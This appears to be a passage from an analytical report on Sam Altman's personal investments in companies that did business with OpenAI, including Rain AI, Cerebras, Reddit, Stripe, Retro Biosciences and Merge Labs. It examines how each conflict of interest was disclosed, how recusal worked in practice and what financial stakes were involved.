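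Altman invested in two such companies, Rain AI and Cerebras. In 2023 he also began seeking money for a far larger chip venture.

### Rain AI and the $51 million letter

An ordinary chip moves data back and forth between its processor and a separate memory, which takes time and power. Rain AI, a startup founded in 2017, wanted to do the calculations closer to the memory. Altman invested in 2018. He had put in more than $1 million, according to a December 2023 WIRED report cited by the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. Y Combinator also backed the company.

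In 2019, while Altman was its chief executive, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available.

Such a letter can still be worth a lot to a startup that has no product. Investors in a chip company fund years of development before the first sale, and they worry that nobody will want the finished chip. A letter from a well-known customer eases that worry. If the letter persuades new investors to value a $20 million startup at $40 million, someone who owns 5% gains $1 million on paper, and the customer has spent nothing. The gain lasts only if the chips work, but the startup can use the money it raises in the meantime.

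OpenAI's name was particularly useful to Rain because OpenAI knew more about AI computing than almost any other buyer. An investor might have taken OpenAI's letter as an independent expert opinion, even though Altman, who ran OpenAI, owned part of Rain. This gave Altman a conflict of interest. It is not publicly known whether he proposed the letter, who signed it, or whether OpenAI's directors knew about his stake at the time.

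OpenAI never bought any of the chips. The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup* reported, citing a person who knew of the agreement, that the chip purchase depended on a successful pilot. Rain later tried to sell the whole company but found no buyer, and almost all its employees left. OpenAI considered buying Rain but acquired only some of its patents.

This outcome is good evidence that OpenAI did not feel obliged to rescue Rain for Altman's sake. OpenAI set a technical condition and kept to it, and Altman probably lost most of his investment. However, the price of the patents is not public, and any payment would have gone to a company he partly owned. The outcome also doesn't show whether the 2019 letter was proper, because Rain could use the letter to attract investors for years even if OpenAI never bought a chip.

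### The plan for new factories

Altman's next chip project was much more ambitious. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and a few Asian companies, above all Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture nearly all the advanced ones. In the autumn of 2023 Altman was seeking investors for a venture that would compete with Nvidia. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed him that November, Bloomberg reported that he had been trying to raise tens of billions of dollars for the venture, code-named Tigris, partly from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds.

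He resumed the talks after his return, and the reported sums grew. In January 2024 Bloomberg described a plan for a network of chip factories and named SoftBank and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, among the possible investors. The talks with G42 alone had concerned $8 billion to $10 billion. A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that the project might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Global chip sales were roughly half a trillion dollars in 2023, so the upper figure equalled about 13 years of sales at that rate. The Information later reported that the sum covered all the participants' spending over many years, including land and power. All these reports relied on unnamed sources.

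The reports did not establish who would own the venture. The Financial Times wrote in January 2024 that it might be a subsidiary of OpenAI or a separate company, with OpenAI as its main customer. The Journal described a plan in which investors would pay for the factories, existing chip makers would run them, and OpenAI would promise to buy the chips. No published report described a personal stake for Altman.

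Whether the venture belonged to OpenAI mattered a great deal. If it did, Altman would have been doing his job by raising money for it. If he had owned part of a separate company, he would have had the same conflict as at Helion, with OpenAI buying something far more expensive. Under the duty of loyalty in American company law, an officer who finds a business opportunity that his company might want generally has to offer it to the company before pursuing it himself. A new source of AI chips would plainly interest OpenAI, and investors in the Gulf were probably willing to meet Altman in large part because he ran OpenAI.

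OpenAI's directors apparently knew something about the project by November 2023. The New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported in December that Altman had met Middle Eastern investors in September to discuss a chip project, and that the board was concerned he was not sharing all his plans. The board's public statement about his dismissal did not mention chips. His supporters can argue that a chief executive has to explore ideas before there is anything definite to present, which is a reasonable defence of a few early conversations. The defence is weaker once he is discussing billions of dollars with foreign governments' funds, because investors would then want to know whether they were dealing with OpenAI or with Altman.

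By February 2024, OpenAI itself was answering questions about the talks, and said it had held productive discussions about expanding the world's supply of chips, energy and data centres. This suggests that the plan had become an OpenAI project by then, however it began.

OpenAI never built the factories. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the company had dropped the idea for the time being because of the cost and time required, and was designing its own chip with Broadcom for TSMC to manufacture. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data-centre project whose first funders included SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Fintool, a financial research site, noted that OpenAI has since announced deals with Broadcom for custom chips and with AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. OpenAI therefore took over much of what Altman had wanted to do. He has no known personal stake in any of these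 projects, so they do not give him the conflict that a separate company of his own would have.

### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

Unlike Rain, Cerebras made working chips and sold them to OpenAI. Manufacturers normally cut a round wafer of silicon into many small chips. Cerebras turns the whole wafer into one chip the size of a dinner plate, 58 times larger than the leading conventional AI chip. Data can stay on that chip instead of moving between several, so the chip is very fast at inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Cerebras (2026) advertised speeds up to 15 times those of leading rivals for many tasks.

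OpenAI's connection with Cerebras is almost as old as Cerebras itself. The two companies considered a partnership as early as 2017, according to court documents from the Musk case cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. OpenAI's founders also once considered a merger with Cerebras. Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017 too, according to *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (Fahrutdinov, 2026). It is unclear whether this was before or after the talks. He was already on OpenAI's board but was not yet its chief executive.

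OpenAI and Cerebras signed a contract on Christmas Eve 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. OpenAI agreed to buy computing capacity that draws 750 megawatts of electricity, 15 times what Helion's first plant is supposed to produce. Cerebras is to install it in stages through 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, put the price at more than $10 billion. In May, Cerebras put it at more than $20 billion in its prospectus. The company's 2025 revenue was about $510 million, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), so the contract was worth almost 40 times a year's sales. It also helped to address investors' concern that Cerebras depended too heavily on customers in Abu Dhabi.

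OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion in January 2026 to expand production and data centres. Cerebras has until the end of 2032 to repay the loan, in cash or in computing capacity.

In return for its order and the loan, OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. That price is a thousandth of a cent per share, so OpenAI could buy all 33.4 million shares for about $334. It earns the rights in three parts. The table shows the value of each part at $185 a share, the price at which Cerebras sold stock to the public in May 2026.

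| Shares | What has to happen | Value at $185 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | OpenAI makes the $1 billion loan (done) | $825 million |
| 5.6 million | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, using a 30-day average share price, or OpenAI makes certain payments | $1.0 billion |
| 23.4 million | Agreed delivery dates for computing capacity arrive, in stages | $4.3 billion |

To earn all of the last part of the warrants, OpenAI would have to use its options to buy more capacity, up to 2 gigawatts in total. The warrants work partly as a discount, because Cerebras gives back, in shares, some of what OpenAI pays. But OpenAI could earn the first two parts, worth $1.9 billion at the offer price, long before it had paid for most of the capacity.

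The condition in the second part gave OpenAI a strong interest in a successful listing. Cerebras had about 217 million shares after the offering, so a $40 billion value required an average price of roughly $184, almost exactly the offer price. Altman appeared in a video promoting the offering and called Cerebras's product "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now", according to The Information's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*.

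OpenAI had far more to gain from that endorsement than Altman did, although his personal shares make it look bad. At the offer price, the second part of the warrants was worth about $1 billion, while Altman's shares were worth about $16.5 million. A chief executive with no Cerebras shares would have had good reason to make the same video.

### Why reports of Altman's stake differ tenfold

Accounts of the Musk trial put Altman's holding in Cerebras at $3.2 million, while later reports put it at about $30 million. Both figures are right because they value the same 89,373 shares on different dates. Fahrutdinov reported the share count from the court documents and cited Business Insider's estimate of about $30 million after trading began.

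The share prices in Cerebras's prospectus confirm this. Investors paid $36.23 a share in the autumn of 2025, and 89,373 shares at that price come to $3.2 million, the value in the court exhibit for 31 December. The next table adds Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who owned about 77,000 shares in late 2025, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. The table is based on the assumption that neither man has bought or sold any since. The values at the first day's close come from the newsletter Newcomer (2026).

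| Date | Price per share | Altman | Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, autumn 2025 | $36.23 | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Funding round, January 2026 | $89.02 | $8.0 million | $6.9 million |
| Public offering, May 2026 | $185 | $16.5 million | $14.2 million |
| First trade, 14 May 2026 | $350 | $31.3 million | $27.0 million |
| Close, 14 May 2026 | About $310 | $27.6 million | $24 million |

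The exhibit's date therefore makes Altman's financial interest look smaller. OpenAI had already signed the contract by 31 December, but the exhibit valued his shares at a price investors had set before the signing. Two days after Molo showed the $3.2 million figure in court, the shares were worth almost nine times as much.

The contract was one of several reasons for the rise. The price more than doubled between the autumn and January funding rounds, and the OpenAI deal was the biggest known change at Cerebras in those months. Cerebras added Amazon's cloud business as a partner in March, and stock-market investors were eager to buy shares in AI companies. Bloomberg's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026) put the company's market value at about $67 billion on its first day of trading.

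By late June, Altman's shares were still worth more than six times their December value, according to Wallstreetcn, which implies a price above $217. OpenAI has therefore probably met the $40 billion condition. Cerebras shares rose another 17% in November after the company reported surging chip revenue and a deal with Microsoft (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Each large new customer makes the value of Altman's shares depend a little less on OpenAI.

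### Who approved the contract

OpenAI is not known to have said publicly who approved the Cerebras contract. Its announcement, OpenAI (2026), quoted Sachin Katti, an OpenAI executive, on the need for faster answers and a mix of suppliers, but did not mention that Altman and Brockman owned shares in Cerebras. The Decoder reported in January that Altman was an investor, but the size of his stake became public only through the trial.

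Molo asked Altman about the contract in court, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* listed Cerebras among the companies that Musk's lawyers used to attack Altman's credibility. In his published answer, Altman said in general terms that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate. If he defined recusal as he did for Helion, he could still have proposed the deal and argued for it. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's questions about his stake, and Cerebras declined to comment.

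Brockman, who might have stood in for Altman, had the same conflict. He testified that he held Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. A takeover is a more direct conflict than a supply contract because the buyer pays the shareholders. Brockman also publicly supported the January deal. None of this shows that either man approved it. OpenAI's independent directors may well have done so, and they were the obvious people to decide because Altman and Brockman both owned part of the supplier.

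### How much a small stake matters

Altman owned about 0.04% of Cerebras after its listing. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion and all the extra money eventually reached shareholders, his share would be about $410,000. The same overpayment to Helion would bring him $310 million through a 31% stake. Someone worth $4 billion seems unlikely to damage his own company for $410,000.

As with Oklo, Altman could gain more from a higher share price than from an overpayment. The rise from $36 to $310 added about $24 million to the value of his holding, which was about 0.6% of his estimated fortune. The OpenAI contract caused only part of the rise.

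Altman's stake in a company affects how strongly he might be tempted to favor it, and the size of the contract determines how much OpenAI could lose if he did. His stake in Helion is enormous, but OpenAI has so far acquired only rights to buy power. OpenAI has to pay Cerebras more than $20 billion, though Altman's stake there is small. Overpaying by one percent would cost OpenAI more than $200 million, so it would be worth having people with no shares in Cerebras check the terms, even if the risk that Altman's stake influenced him is slight.

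Brockman's case shows how much it matters whether an executive also owns part of the buyer. His OpenAI stake was worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company at the reported listing value of $850 billion. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, he would lose about $35 million through his OpenAI stake and gain about $350,000 through his Cerebras stake, so he has a strong financial reason to want a low price. Altman has almost no OpenAI stake, so he would lose next to nothing. Shares in OpenAI would easily outweigh the conflict from a Cerebras holding this small, though they would make little difference with a holding as large as Altman's in Helion.

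Company rules rarely specify how large a stake must be to pose a problem. Under Cerebras's policy on related-party transactions, the audit committee considers "the materiality and character" of the related party's interest and whether the terms are commercially reasonable. The policy covers Cerebras's directors, executives and owners of more than 5%, so it does not apply to Altman. The related-party section of the prospectus describes OpenAI's contract, loan and warrants but does not mention Altman's shares.

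SEC rules generally don't treat an executive as having a material interest in a deal if the executive's only interest is a stake in the other company, and the filing company's executives, directors and large shareholders together own less than 10% of it. Altman and Brockman together own less than 0.1% of Cerebras, so OpenAI could probably leave their shares out of the related-party section of its public S-1. It would have to address Altman's stake in Helion.

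The 10% limit spares companies from listing every trivial holding, and Altman's Cerebras stake is close to trivial on its own. But, as with Oklo, he could have tried to sell it before OpenAI negotiated the contract, and so could Brockman with his. Each stake would have brought roughly $3 million at the autumn price. Private buyers evidently existed, because Cerebras disclosed that since 2023 it had repeatedly waived its right to buy shares that existing owners wanted to sell to others. A sale by both men would have left OpenAI with one less conflict to manage in a $20 billion purchase.

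## Reddit, Stripe and smaller companies that dealt with OpenAI

Altman says he stayed out of OpenAI's decisions about Helion, but he testified that he took part in its negotiations with Reddit, the online discussion site, while he was one of Reddit's largest shareholders. Two years before his testimony, OpenAI had said publicly that another executive led the deal. The payments company Stripe and four startups are also on the court exhibit's list of companies that did business with OpenAI, but far less is known about Altman's part in those deals.

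### Altman's history with Reddit

Altman, who knew Reddit's founders from Y Combinator, began investing in the company in 2014 (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman’s decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion*). He was briefly its interim chief executive that year and sat on its board until 2022, leaving as the company prepared to go public (The Verge, *Sam Altman owns a big chunk of Reddit*).

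Altman was still a Reddit director when he made some of his largest purchases of its shares. Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) shows that funds he managed bought $50 million of shares in the first half of 2021, at $42.47 each, and another $10 million later that year, at $61.79. Reddit reported both purchases as related-party transactions.

By early 2024, Altman and his entities held 12,158,559 Reddit shares. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024) put this at 8.7% of the company, compared with 3.3% for Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman. Altman sold no shares when Reddit went public that March, according to Fortune (2024). His entities' stake was worth about $413 million at the offer price of $34 and more than $600 million by the end of the first day of trading.

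In a letter to investors in the registration statement, Huffman wrote that Reddit expected its data to remain a key element in training language models. The potential conflict was already clear, because OpenAI was an obvious customer for that data and its chief executive was Reddit's third-largest shareholder.

### The content deal and a one-day gain

OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership on 16 May 2024. OpenAI received real-time access to Reddit's posts for use in ChatGPT and other products. Reddit could build features for its users and moderators on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit.

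The companies did not publish a price, but the figure given in court two years later was $200 million. Knowledge at Wharton, citing Reuters, reported that the deal could bring Reddit $50 million to $60 million a year. The two figures are consistent if the contract lasts between three and four years.

Reddit's shares closed at $56.38 just before the announcement, according to Fortune (2024). They rose almost 14% early the next day and closed at $62.04, a price given in a filing by Reddit (2024). The table applies the gain of $5.66 a share between the two closes to the holdings listed in the registration statement, assuming they had not changed since.

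| Holder | Shares | Gain on 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrazine Capital II | 9,854,419 | $56 million |
| Apollo Projects (three funds) | 1,339,012 | $8 million |
| Altman Holdco | 965,128 | $5 million |
| Total | 12,158,559 | $69 million |

The total matches the figure the Wall Street Journal calculated in 2024. But it overstates what Altman himself gained, because SEC rules count someone as the beneficial owner of shares if he can vote or sell them, even when others will receive most of the profit. Hydrazine's second fund held 81% of these shares, and the University of Michigan was a large investor in that fund.

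As a rough lower estimate, Altman's share of the one-day gain would be about $18 million if he owned all of Altman Holdco, had put none of his own money into the funds, and received the customary 20% of their profits. If he had supplied much of the funds' money himself, his share would be higher, though less than the full $69 million.

Reddit's shares fell 5.5% during the day of the announcement, so measuring from the previous day's close would reduce the total gain to about $29 million. The announcement day's close is the better starting point because the news came out after the market had closed, but some of the later rise may have been a recovery from that fall.

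Even so, Knowledge at Wharton reported that the rise in Reddit's share price was on track to add $1.2 billion to the company's market value, six times the $200 million that OpenAI was to pay. Investors probably took the deal as a sign that other AI companies would pay for Reddit's data too. Altman therefore stood to gain much more from OpenAI signing the deal than from the price it agreed to. If OpenAI had overpaid by $20 million, his entities' share of the excess would have been only about $1.7 million.

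Altman probably could not have taken the gain immediately, since existing shareholders usually cannot sell for about six months after a listing. By the end of October 2024, Reddit's shares had reached $114 after strong earnings, and Confino valued the stake at more than $1 billion.

Reuters reported that Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025, but did not give a date or price. OpenAI still described him as a shareholder on 16 May 2024, so he sold between those dates. In October 2024, Confino wrote that he held 12.2 million shares, which might narrow the period, but that number could come from the registration statement. He should therefore have no financial interest in Reddit when the contract comes up for renewal.

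### Two accounts of the negotiations

OpenAI (2024) ended the announcement by disclosing that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer (Brad Lightcap) had led the partnership, and that its "independent Board of Directors" had approved it. OpenAI did not give the size of Altman's stake or mention any part he had played in the talks.

In court in May 2026, Altman told his own side's lawyer that he was recused from related-party transactions and let the boards of the companies involved decide, Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked him about Reddit and said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations.

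Altman did not deny taking part. According to GeekWire, he said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board asked him to participate because he had the most context. "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," he told the court, and said that other people were in the room with him. He called this arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

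The two accounts agree that Altman owned Reddit shares and that the board approved the deal. Both could also be true about the negotiations, since Lightcap could have led them while Altman joined the mediation. But even if the 2024 disclosure was accurate, it was misleading, because most people who read it would have assumed that Altman had stayed out of the talks. OpenAI named Lightcap as the executive in charge, presumably to reassure readers about the conflict of interest, and didn't mention that Altman had also negotiated.

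Altman's use of the word "recusal" is also hard to accept. The definition he gave for Helion was already narrow. With Reddit, he stayed out of the final approval but helped negotiate the terms, and a recusal would normally keep someone out of both. The arrangement he described is closer to a different safeguard, in which directors who know about an executive's interest let him take part and then judge the result themselves.

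That safeguard can be legitimate, because American company law generally gives a deal more protection if informed directors with no personal interest in it have approved it. The board also had a practical reason to want Altman there. He had known Reddit's founders for almost 20 years and had been the company's chief executive and a director, so he might have been able to settle a dispute that strangers could not.

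The same history made Altman a risky choice to negotiate for OpenAI. In a legal dispute, one side's gain is usually the other's loss, and he had more money in Reddit than in OpenAI. GeekWire did not report who had threatened legal action, but presumably it was Reddit, over OpenAI's use of its posts. The directors could have asked Altman to brief Lightcap and the lawyers on Reddit's history and then leave the talks to them. Having other people in the room was a limited safeguard, because Lightcap and any other OpenAI staff ultimately worked for Altman.

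It is also unclear which directors asked Altman to take part, because OpenAI replaced most of its board after his dismissal in November 2023 and the published reports of his testimony do not say when the mediation began. Minutes or emails could confirm his account, but none have been published. The only published evidence that the board invited him is his own testimony, although he gave it under oath and OpenAI's directors could contradict it if it were false.

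There is no sign that OpenAI got a bad deal. Google had agreed to license Reddit's content a few months earlier, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and OpenAI reportedly paid about the same or slightly less. Google's price is a fairly good benchmark because its chief executive was not a major Reddit shareholder. OpenAI could not have bought the same material from anyone else, so Altman's stake in Reddit mattered mainly for whether OpenAI signed and how much it paid, whereas his stake in Helion could have affected which energy company OpenAI chose.

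Reddit had its own reasons to examine the deal. Its policy, which is much like Oklo's and took effect when Reddit went public, requires the audit committee to approve significant transactions with owners of more than 5% of its voting shares or with companies affiliated with them. Altman's entities owned well over that share, and OpenAI was arguably an affiliated company because he ran it. Neither company mentioned a review by Reddit's directors in the announcement.

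### Stripe

Altman's stake in Stripe was worth $633 million at the end of 2025, making it the second-largest holding in the court exhibit, after his Helion stake. Stripe lets businesses accept card payments online and manages subscriptions for them. OpenAI has used it since 2023 to charge people for ChatGPT.

The relationship grew in September 2025, when OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Stripe processed the payments. The two companies also wrote a technical standard that lets an AI system place an order with a shop.

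OpenAI does not appear to have said who chose Stripe for either purpose, or whether Altman took part. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not have been an ideal person to decide in Altman's place, because he had been Stripe's chief technology officer before co-founding OpenAI.

Altman's stake in Stripe is large, but Stripe is a weaker case of a conflict of interest than Helion or Reddit, partly because a chief executive with no Stripe shares might easily have chosen it too. It is one of the standard payment companies for internet businesses, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also uses it.

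OpenAI's business also makes little difference to Stripe's value. Share sales in 2025 valued Stripe at roughly $90 billion to $107 billion, so Altman owned about 0.6% or 0.7% of it. Suppose OpenAI sent $10 billion a year through Stripe and paid a tenth of a percentage point more than a competitor would have charged. Stripe would gain $10 million a year at OpenAI's expense, and Altman's share of that gain would be about $65,000. Even if investors valued the extra profit at 30 times its annual amount, his stake would gain only about $2 million, or 0.3%. By comparison, OpenAI's proposed investment in Helion would have increased the paper value of his Helion stake more than sixfold.

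The shopping feature deserves more attention than ordinary card processing because OpenAI was helping to decide how people will pay when AI systems shop for them. An early lead could be worth a lot to Stripe if such purchases become common. But the standard is open to other payment companies, and PayPal adopted it about a month later, which makes it less likely that OpenAI designed the system to keep Stripe's competitors out.

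### The purchase of Software Applications

OpenAI bought Software Applications in October 2025. The startup made Sky, an assistant for Macs that can process what is on the screen and carry out tasks in the user's apps. OpenAI planned to build this ability into ChatGPT, and all of Sky's staff joined OpenAI.

OpenAI (2025) disclosed in its announcement that an investment fund "associated with Sam Altman" had held a passive investment in the startup. A passive investor normally has no role in running the company. OpenAI also said that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, had led the purchase, and that its board's independent Transaction and Audit Committees had approved it. The audit committee is responsible for reviewing conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers.

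This disclosure was better than the one about Reddit because OpenAI identified two committees instead of the board in general and described the kind of investment the fund had made. But OpenAI did not name the fund, give the size of its stake, or say whether Altman had suggested the purchase. The word "passive" describes his role at Software Applications, not his role at OpenAI, which decided to buy the company.

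The sums were probably small by Altman's standards. Software Applications had raised only $6.5 million, from Altman, Figma's chief executive Dylan Field and others, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Buys Mac AI Interface Builder Software Applications Incorporated*. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but if it had been $100 million, for example, a fund that owned 5% would have received $5 million, some of which would have belonged to its other investors.

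OpenAI has not attached such statements to every deal. Its announcement of the Cerebras contract three months later had none.

| Deal | What OpenAI disclosed about Altman | Who led the deal | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, May 2024 | He was a shareholder | Chief operating officer | Independent board |
| Software Applications, October 2025 | A fund associated with him held a passive investment | Nick Turley and Fidji Simo | Transaction and Audit Committees |
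| Cerebras, January 2026 | Nothing | Not stated | Not stated |

A rule that explains all three is hard to find. OpenAI might have thought Altman's Cerebras stake, then worth a few million dollars, too small to mention, but his fund's investment in Software Applications was probably small too. OpenAI also cannot be disclosing his interest only when it buys a whole company, because the Reddit deal was a commercial contract. It may have told its directors about the Cerebras shares and decided not to tell the public. Outsiders cannot assume that Altman has no stake in a company just because OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one.

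### Humane, Lattice and Formation Bio

Humane made the AI Pin, a small device worn on clothing that used OpenAI's models to answer spoken questions. According to press reports in 2023, Altman owned about 15% of Humane and was its largest shareholder. Because OpenAI was the supplier, the concern would be that it gave Humane cheaper or earlier access to its models than other customers got, but there is no public evidence of that. The pin sold poorly, and HP bought most of Humane's assets in early 2025 for $116 million, less than investors had put into the company. A few months later, OpenAI agreed to pay about $6 billion for io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, to develop its own AI devices.

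Lattice, whose legal name is Degree, sells software that companies use for performance reviews and other personnel work. Altman held a stake in the company, and his brother Jack co-founded it and ran it for years. Reuters did not report the value of Altman's stake or what business Lattice had done with OpenAI. A software subscription would be a trivial purchase for a company of OpenAI's size, but the deal may have been something else.

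Formation Bio, formerly called Trialspark, uses AI to speed up drug development, especially clinical trials. Altman had invested by 2021, though Reuters gave no value for his stake. In May 2024, the same month as the Reddit deal, Formation Bio announced that it would work with OpenAI and the French drug maker Sanofi on AI software for developing medicines. It raised $372 million the following month, and the partnership with OpenAI may have helped it attract investors. But Sanofi had no known ties to Altman, so its decision to work with Formation Bio is some evidence that the startup had more to offer than his backing.

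## Retro Biosciences, Merge Labs and Stoke Space

OpenAI can help a company Altman backs without buying anything from it. It did joint research with Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company Altman funded, and invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company he co-founded. In 2025 Altman also explored a deal in which OpenAI would have bought or taken control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office has a stake.

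| | Retro Biosciences | Merge Labs | Stoke Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to OpenAI | Joint protein research from about early 2024 | Investment announced in January 2026 | Takeover talks in 2025 |
| Altman's interest | $258 million stake | Co-founder and director, reportedly without shares | Family office stake of unknown size |
| When the press revealed his interest | March 2023 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
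| Who proposed the tie | Retro | Not public | Altman |
| Who approved it at OpenAI | Research team formed it; no board approval mentioned | Not stated | No deal to approve |
| What OpenAI gained | Laboratory tests of its model | Shares and joint research | Nothing known |

### Retro and the redesigned proteins

Retro aims to add ten years to the average human lifespan. When it announced itself in mid-2022, it had $180 million and was vague about where the money came from. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed the following March that Altman had supplied all of it. His stake was worth $258 million at the end of 2025, according to the court exhibit that Reuters published. That is 43% more than he first put in, though he may have added money since.

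One of Retro's projects is to make old cells young again. Four proteins, called the Yamanaka factors after the Nobel laureate who discovered their effect, can turn an adult skin cell into a stem cell that can become any kind of tissue. But the process takes three weeks or more, and usually fewer than one cell in a thousand converts.

Retro wanted better versions of the proteins, but there are far too many candidates to test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position can hold any of 20 kinds. Two of the four factors, SOX2 and KLF4, are 317 and 513 amino acids long, which allows roughly 10^1000 variants. Conventional searches change only a few amino acids at a time.

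According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), the company started with a scaled-down version of GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, along with text about biology and data on which proteins interact. Retro's scientists used the resulting model, GPT-4b micro, to propose new versions of SOX2 and KLF4. They then tested them in human cells, looking for markers that show a cell is turning into a stem cell.

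More than 30% of the SOX2 designs tested outperformed the natural protein, although they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. Fewer than 10% of candidates usually succeed in conventional searches. Nearly half of the KLF4 designs beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round, whereas an earlier attempt by experts to improve KLF4 had produced one success in 19.

OpenAI's headline result was that the best new proteins together raised the markers more than 50-fold, but the natural proteins produce so little of some markers at that stage that any clear improvement is a large multiple. The effect is clearer in a later experiment, in which Retro used a different delivery method on cells from three donors over 50, and more than 30% of the cells began to show key markers within a week. The resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into all the main types of tissue.

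The evidence that the proteins rejuvenate cells is weaker. Cells with the new proteins had less DNA damage after exposure to a toxic drug, but the one published comparison with the natural factors was barely statistically significant. All these experiments took place in laboratory dishes, and a treatment for patients would need many more years of work.

### Whether Retro got a favour

Retro approached OpenAI about a year before the project became public, according to the January 2025 MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science*. OpenAI told the magazine that neither side paid the other, that Altman had no direct part in the project, and that his other investments never influence its decisions.

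Even without a direct part in the project, Altman could have introduced the two companies or encouraged them to work together, though there is no evidence that he did. OpenAI's third assurance is hard for any company to give. The magazine had revealed Altman's role at Retro in 2023, so OpenAI's researchers could easily have known about it when Retro approached them. They may have taken the proposal more seriously for that reason, even if Altman never mentioned it.

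If no money changed hands, OpenAI may have undercharged Retro, though it did not overpay. OpenAI supplied a custom model, computing power and the time of its researchers, two of whom led the model's development with a colleague from Retro. A drug company would normally expect to pay for such help or give up a share of future sales. OpenAI has not said who owns the rights to the new proteins, and those rights could matter more than any fee if one of the proteins leads to a treatment.

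The magazine suggested that the association with OpenAI could also help Retro hire staff and raise funds. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-Lacroix, did not answer when asked whether the company was raising money. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that it was seeking $1 billion. If the joint work led new investors to value Retro 10% more highly, a stake the size of Altman's at the end of 2025 would gain about $26 million.

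OpenAI had a good reason of its own to take part. It could learn little from computer tests about whether a designed protein would work in a cell, so it needed a laboratory. Retro had one, and its scientists knew these proteins well. GPT-4b micro was OpenAI's first model focused on biological data, and Aaron Jaech of OpenAI said the project was meant to show "that we're serious about contributing to science". Google DeepMind had already earned a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

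Both sides therefore contributed something valuable, and the exchange may well have been fair, but that is difficult to check because neither put a price on what it gave. Other laboratories could also have tested the model, and OpenAI has not said whether it considered any.

A note at the end of OpenAI's August 2025 article disclosed that Altman was an investor in Retro and stated that "OpenAI's research team formed the collaboration". Both statements are consistent with the magazine's account, but "an investor" understates Altman's role, since he had provided all of Retro's first $180 million.

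### OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands, so that a person can, for example, move a cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company in this field, implants fine electrodes in the brain. Merge Labs hopes to avoid implanting electrodes by using molecules to connect with nerve cells and ultrasound to carry the information.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs*, published on 15 January 2026, announced that the company was joining Merge's first funding round. OpenAI did not say how much it was investing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cited Bloomberg's figure of $252 million for the whole round, in which Bain Capital and the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell also reportedly took part. According to a TechCrunch source cited in AiNews' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance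 brain computer interfaces*, OpenAI made the largest investment, at a valuation of $850 million. If OpenAI supplied half the money, for instance, it would own about 15% of Merge, or about 11% if the valuation excluded the new money.

OpenAI said it invested in Merge because technology becomes more useful when people can express what they want more directly. It also argued that brain-computer interfaces will need AI to interpret weak and noisy brain signals, and agreed to work with Merge on AI models for scientific research. This interest is plausible, since OpenAI was already developing its own consumer devices. It could learn early whether people will one day use ChatGPT without typing or speaking, while sharing the risk with other investors.

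The participation of other investors is some evidence that the price was reasonable, although Altman's name and OpenAI's money may have attracted them. Padmanabhan (2026), in *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs*, described the deal as part of an "increasingly circular web" around OpenAI. The concern is that OpenAI funds companies that then promote or use its products, which makes it harder to tell how much demand would exist without OpenAI's money.

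Who proposed the investment is not public. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's ventures team would provide most of the money and that Altman supported the deal but would not invest himself, according to Stocktwits' *Musk–Altman Battle Heats Up With OpenAI’s Reported $850M Bet On Neuralink Competitor*. The ventures team's role may explain why an investor database attributed the investment to the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI's announcement mentions only OpenAI, not the fund.

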